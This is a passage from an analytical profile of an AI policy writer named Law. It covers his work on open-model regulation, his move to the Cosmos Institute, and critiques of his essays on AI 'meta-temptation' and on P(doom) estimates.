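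### Comment pieces and a podcast

Law had already written about open models in his May 2023 column on the AI "culture war". It opens with a letter from Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress, urging the White House to act against unsafe releases such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights and few controls. She also suggested export controls. Law describes one camp of researchers that wants to offer models through a controlled interface and learn from how people use them, and another that wants to publish the weights with few or no controls. He asks for a middle ground and suggests that labs pay more attention to users as part of the system. He did not say what rule would follow from this until his paper with Krier a few months later.

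*There's No Such Thing as 'Generative AI'* (2023), an essay for the trade site AI Business, is more combative. Law argues that machine learning and AI are separate traditions, that generative AI systems depend on human labour, and that chatbots go back to ELIZA, a 1964 program at MIT. He is most convincing on labour. OpenAI's contractor in Kenya paid workers to read and label harmful text. Law also expects people will have to oversee and correct generative AI's output, much as postal workers corrected the errors of early mail-sorting machines.

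His claim that neural networks are not AI is much weaker, because the 1955 proposal that introduced the term "artificial intelligence" listed "neuron nets" among its topics. He also writes that language models are "next-word predictors" with almost no understanding of meaning, and gives the example of ChatGPT recommending crushed porcelain in infant milk. This was a fair warning about relying on the chatbots of January 2023, but it was a poor guide to what neural networks could eventually do, as their later mathematical proofs showed.

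In January 2024, Law discussed open source AI regulation and humility in regulation on the podcast Bretton Goods. He and the host evidently disagreed about open models, since Upcarta's listing includes "Me vs Harry on open source AI regulation".

### The employer's interest

Google sells access to its most capable models and does not publish their weights. A rule that left older open models alone but restricted the release of dangerous new ones would affect Google little, and would be a bigger problem for competitors who give their models away. Structured access is also close to what Google already does. International standards would suit it too because, as Belfield notes, multinational companies would rather not satisfy a dozen different sets of rules.

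None of this makes the arguments wrong. Belfield, writing from a university, goes further than Law and Ho. Law and Krier also warned against concentrating power in a few companies, and Google would probably be one of them. They disclosed their jobs at the top of their summary and wrote of "our industry".

The articles are good evidence of the positions Law was willing to defend in public, but weaker evidence of how he weighed the issues privately, because an employee who disagrees with his company can write about something else. It is also unclear whether DeepMind reviewed his drafts. An article that went against Google's interests would be stronger evidence of his own views. The essay on generative AI comes closest, since it accuses parts of the industry of manufacturing the excitement, but the companies it names are OpenAI, Stability AI and Midjourney, and Law may not have been working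 for Google yet.

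## The newsletter and the move to the Cosmos Institute

Law wrote his newsletter, *Learning From Examples*, as his own project and continued it after leaving DeepMind. It is unclear when he started it. The newsletter directory Sidestack lists over a thousand free subscribers and has a description from his DeepMind years, which gives the subject as "AI history, policy, governance and more". The University of Cambridge gives almost the same subject, with ethics in place of policy.

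The later description copied by Newsletterly is much broader. Law now says the newsletter "traces the history of knowing", from Aristotle to artificial intelligence, and he no longer mentions governance. His example topics are the cultural heritage of AI art and the way fiction shapes public policy. The second is close to his paper on MIT, so he seems to have broadened the newsletter without abandoning its old subject.

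He also says that the newsletter has appeared in The Guardian, Vox and the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He doesn't name the articles or say whether these outlets published, quoted or linked to him, so the claim is unconfirmed. Newsletterly marks the newsletter as inactive, with its last post five months old, though such labels are only a rough guide.

Law continued to write, however, and the Cosmos Institute published his essays *The Last Temptation of Claude* on February 13, 2026, and *Not Even Wrong* on February 27.

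### What the institute is and what Law does there

The Cosmos Institute is an American non-profit that launched in 2024. Its founder, Brendan McCord, had sold two companies and written a national AI strategy. He announced the institute on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk, and positioned it between "existential pessimism", whose supporters want to pause AI development because the technology might kill everyone, and accelerationism, whose supporters, in his view, too often treat technology as an end in itself.

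The Cosmos Institute is headquartered in Austin, Texas, and has a research base at Oxford's Human-Centered AI Lab, which the philosopher Philipp Koralus leads. It has supported over 100 prototypes, usually with grants of $1,000 to $10,000 or a little more. It also runs seminars and offers fellowships that pay $75,000 a year.

Law was not one of the four fellows McCord named at the launch. He was still at DeepMind in January 2024 but had left by the time of his undated interview with Form Ventures, which took place just over a year after the launch, probably in late 2025. In the interview he explains why he joined Cosmos but not why he left DeepMind.

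Law's responsibilities as principal researcher are unclear. In June 2026 the institute announced a research group to study autonomy, truth-seeking and decentralisation. The announcement, *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group*, argues that AI makes it much easier to publish, persuade and delegate, and so creates more activity than the institutions of a free society were designed to handle. It does not mention Law. He appears at the top of the institute's research page, which suggests that he is a central member of the group, but he may not lead it.

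Five of the eight new senior research fellows work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, and the other three are academics. One of the five is Sébastien Krier, Law's co-author on open-source models. Fellows at the big companies can bring ideas into widely used products, as the institute wants. But it is a little awkward for a group that studies decentralisation to depend so heavily on the companies where power over AI is concentrated.

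### AI that helps thinking and AI that replaces it

Law told Form Ventures that he uses AI on most days to work through problems and test his reasoning, and that each time he wonders how much of the result is his own thinking. He said this tension between AI that augments people and AI that replaces them was one of his reasons for joining the Cosmos Institute.

He develops the idea in *The Last Temptation of Claude*, an essay named after Anthropic's AI model. It is about akrasia, the Greek word for acting against your own better judgement. Law says akrasia requires believing that some alternative is better, knowing that you are falling short of it, and feeling some struggle. He thinks temptation is partly good for people because resisting it strengthens their ability to direct themselves, and he compares this to how early Christian monks went into the Egyptian desert to train their wills.

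Law then distinguishes two kinds of akrasia. A clear-eyed smoker lights a cigarette while thinking "I shouldn't". A smoker with "means-end" akrasia still wants to be healthy but decides one cigarette won't hurt, so doesn't see smoking it as a failure. Law puts reliance on AI in the second category, because people tell themselves that the core ideas are theirs or that they will review the draft anyway.

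He thinks AI is worse than cigarettes in one respect, because seeing through an excuse takes deliberation, which the user has handed over to the AI. He therefore calls AI a "meta-temptation", a temptation to remove the conditions under which ordinary temptation occurs.

Law answers the objection that editing an AI draft still takes judgement by saying that editors evaluate text rather than generate it. He says he often works out what he means while searching for the right words, even when declining an invitation, and that someone who starts from a finished draft never sees the alternatives. He adds that people are tempted to do less however much effort they are making, so those who rewrite are tempted to revise instead, and those who edit are tempted to skim.

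This reply shows that something is lost, but not how much. A draft can also help writers think, because reading a slightly wrong sentence is a good way to discover what they meant. Law also claims that people who start by outsourcing emails go on to outsource memos, proposals and finally arguments, but he gives no data for this. Researchers could test it by following new users for a year.

The argument also applies to fewer people than Law suggests. By his own first condition, someone who never believed a routine email deserved much thought is not weak-willed for delegating it. The essay works best for people who, like Law, already believe they should read the paper rather than the summary.

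His opening example is weaker still. In a 1972 experiment at Stanford, young children could eat one marshmallow immediately or wait fifteen minutes for two, and those who waited seemed to do better in later life. A larger study in 2018 found only a mild correlation after controlling for things like household income and parents' education. Law infers from this that self-control is at least partly learned. He may well be right, but the 2018 study tested whether waiting predicts later success, and controlling for parents' education does not separate upbringing from inheritance.

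### The argument against P(doom)

*Not Even Wrong* is about p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. Law traces the term to an inside joke in the late 2000s among rationalists, the community around forums like LessWrong. It became widely known after researchers signed an open letter about AI's dangers in 2023. He reports estimates of 95 to 100 per cent from Eliezer Yudkowsky, 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton and zero from the investor Marc Andreessen, as well as a mean of about 14 per cent among surveyed AI researchers.

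His argument against using such numbers goes roughly like this:

1. A probability can describe how often something happens, or how strongly someone believes that it will. Every P(doom) is of the second kind, since nobody has a set of past AI extinctions to count.
2. The rules for degrees of belief require only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other. Estimates of 50 and 95 per cent can both pass.
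3. Calling the number a personal belief doesn't remove the need for comparable cases. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that every interpretation of probability faces this problem. AI extinction could count as a new technology going wrong or as a species-level catastrophe, and each description suggests a different number.
4. A useful probability is one that the world can correct. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to work out that about 36 in 100 children died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown his mistake.
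5. Nothing could correct a P(doom) of 30 per cent in this way. If AI goes well, that was the 70 per cent, and if it goes badly, that was the 30.
6. Funders and governments should therefore not use the number to decide how to spend money.

Taken alone, step 5 would also count against ordinary weather forecasts, since a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow is compatible with both rain and sunshine. Law accepts a forecaster's 17 per cent for a ceasefire because the same person has given that probability to many other events, and about 17 per cent of them happened. So his real objection is that nobody has a track record of forecasting anything like human extinction. This is a good objection, but it is more modest than his title, which he takes from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's verdict on a paper too far removed from evidence to be false.

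Evidence can also change someone's P(doom) before the outcome is known. Suppose they start at 30 per cent, then see a safety test result that they consider half as likely if disaster is coming as if it isn't. Their odds fall from 30:70 to 15:70, or about 18 per cent. Law would reply that "half as likely" is another guess, because no model connects laboratory findings about deceptive AI to the fate of humanity. He contrasts this with COVID-19, where researchers could check models built on hospital data against actual deaths. He is right that the connection is loose, but people can argue about it in detail. That gives them a better basis for settling a disagreement than he allows when he says there is no principled way to do so.

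Law calls Andreessen's estimate of zero "a logical impossibility", because nobody can rule out an event whose conditions have never been tested. Zero isn't strictly a contradiction, but it is a bad estimate, because someone who starts there can never revise it, whatever the evidence. So some estimates are worse than others even without a track record.

Step 6 depends on how people use the number. The expected loss from a disaster is its probability times its size:

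expected loss = *p* × *L*

With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and far more if future generations count. Law warns that tiny, invented probabilities can dominate a budget this way. McCord had made a similar complaint before the Cosmos Institute's launch, and a commenter on the launch post replied that they had never met anyone working on AI risk who put the danger below 1 per cent, and that most put it between 5 and 99.5. A 5 per cent risk would be worrying even if the stakes weren't astronomical, but the width of that range supports Law's complaint that the probabilities are invented.

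Law does not dismiss the danger. He wants researchers to make testable claims, such as that a certain kind of training will produce deceptive behaviour, and institutions to fund a range of approaches and set thresholds for observable harm. He points out that governments prepare for pandemics without a headline probability. But pandemics recur, so planners can draw on past cases. A funder who gives AI safety a tenth of the budget is also judging how likely disaster is, and writing down that probability at least lets other people dispute it.

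The commenters on the launch post had asked McCord to engage with the specific arguments for expecting a catastrophe. Law's essay only partly does this, because he criticises the number but mostly does not address the reasoning behind it.

Law's views, or at least his tone, had changed since his Bell Labs article, in which he was much more sceptical of the idea that networks mainly needed to grow. In an aside, he counts early bets on scaling laws, the measured patterns in how AI models improve with size, data and computing power, among "the best calls in recent AI history".

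### Philosopher-builders

The institute wants to train what it calls "philosopher-builders", technologists who can explain why a thing should exist as well as how to make it. Law's examples of what they might build include a recommender system that serves users' aspirations rather than their desire for easy gratification.

Law told Form Ventures that investors pay too much attention to founders' personalities and should look at their first principles. He says a vision attracts staff, customers and capital, and cites LinkedIn, Stripe and Ethereum as ventures built on one. Three successes are weak evidence for this, since plenty of founders with a philosophy have failed. He defines philosopher-builders by their orientation towards human flourishing, but a founder with a bad philosophy could also explain it persuasively and gain the same advantage.

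He also calls them the return of an older type, the early modern theorists whose ideas became constitutions and states, though other people did the building. The Cosmos Institute's example of Benjamin Franklin fits better, because he believed that knowledge should be widely shared and founded a subscription library himself.

### From philosophy to code

McCord's launch post had already described a "philosophy-to-code pipeline", modelled on the way America's founders turned principles into law. In his version for Form Ventures, Law cites Locke, Montesquieu and Adam Smith, writing that their ideas about natural rights, the separation of powers and free markets underpinned constitutions and legal codes "within a generation or two". He thinks philosophical ideas can shape AI systems just as directly.

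The timing fits Montesquieu but not Locke. The American constitution was drafted 39 years after Montesquieu published *The Spirit of the Laws* in 1748, and almost a century after Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* appeared in 1689.

A bigger difference is consent. The American constitution took effect only after elected conventions in nine states had approved a published text. Most adults couldn't vote in those elections, but the proposal was debated in public and could have been defeated. A software company can change overnight how its product treats millions of people without asking any of them. Citizens can also go to court over a constitutional right, while a user who dislikes a design principle can usually only complain or leave.

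Law gives four examples of philosophy-to-code, and they vary in quality:

- Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model to criticise and revise its answers according to written principles. Law compares these to a bill of rights. But a bill of rights limits those in power, whereas Anthropic writes the principles and can rewrite them.
- Community Notes adds context to social media posts when raters who usually disagree both find a note helpful. This is his best example, because the rule for choosing notes embodies an idea about how to find the truth. He credits it to xAI, but Twitter launched it in 2021, before xAI existed. xAI bought the platform in 2025, so he has the owner right and the origin wrong.
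- Meta's Llama 3, a model with published weights, gives users more control. So do Apple's models that run on the user's own device. Both companies also had commercial reasons for these choices, and Law doesn't say which philosophical idea either of them was applying.

The best defence of the analogy is that most institutions were never put to a vote. Nobody voted on Franklin's library, and people who disliked it didn't have to join. The same is true of small tools like those the institute funds. A dominant social network or AI assistant is much harder to leave, so the lack of consent is a serious problem there.

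### Are the institute's values neutral?

The institute's three values were originally reason, decentralisation and human autonomy, and "truth-seeking" later replaced "reason". Law defines truth-seeking as the ability to inquire openly and correct errors, autonomy as "the cultivated capacity for self-direction", and decentralisation as systems that resist coercion, capture and control.

In the Cosmos Institute's *Can Old Ideas Survive the AI Age?*, a reader named Turner Halle objects that not everyone shares the institute's values. China's AI strategy is also explicit and philosophical but starts from different premises, so Halle asks why the institute's values are more than "a well-packaged preference".

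In reply, McCord, not Law, concedes that the values are substantive commitments, but says that they are conditions for having a moral life at all. He argues that a moral code has legitimate force over a person only if that person can genuinely endorse it, which requires autonomy. Even a utilitarian, who puts total welfare above individual judgement, has to use that judgement to become one. Truth-seeking matters because any view worth holding must be open to refutation. Decentralisation follows because nobody is wise enough to decide what is good for everyone, and people need room to make mistakes and leave. McCord thinks China's approach is brittle because it suppresses self-correction, but he calls this "a bet, not a proof".

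The argument about autonomy shows that people need enough of it to accept or reject a way of life, but not that they should keep cultivating it or that technology should help them do so, as the institute needs it to. Someone might freely choose a life of religious obedience and want software that makes obedience easier. McCord raises a similar case from Islamic theology and answers that choosing submission is different from never having had the choice. That is true, but it gives people little reason to keep cultivating autonomy after they have chosen.

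Law himself put this much more briefly. He told Form Ventures that people may have different ideas of the good life, but that "we both find them ourselves". Someone who believes that the good life is inherited, or revealed by God, would disagree that we find it ourselves.
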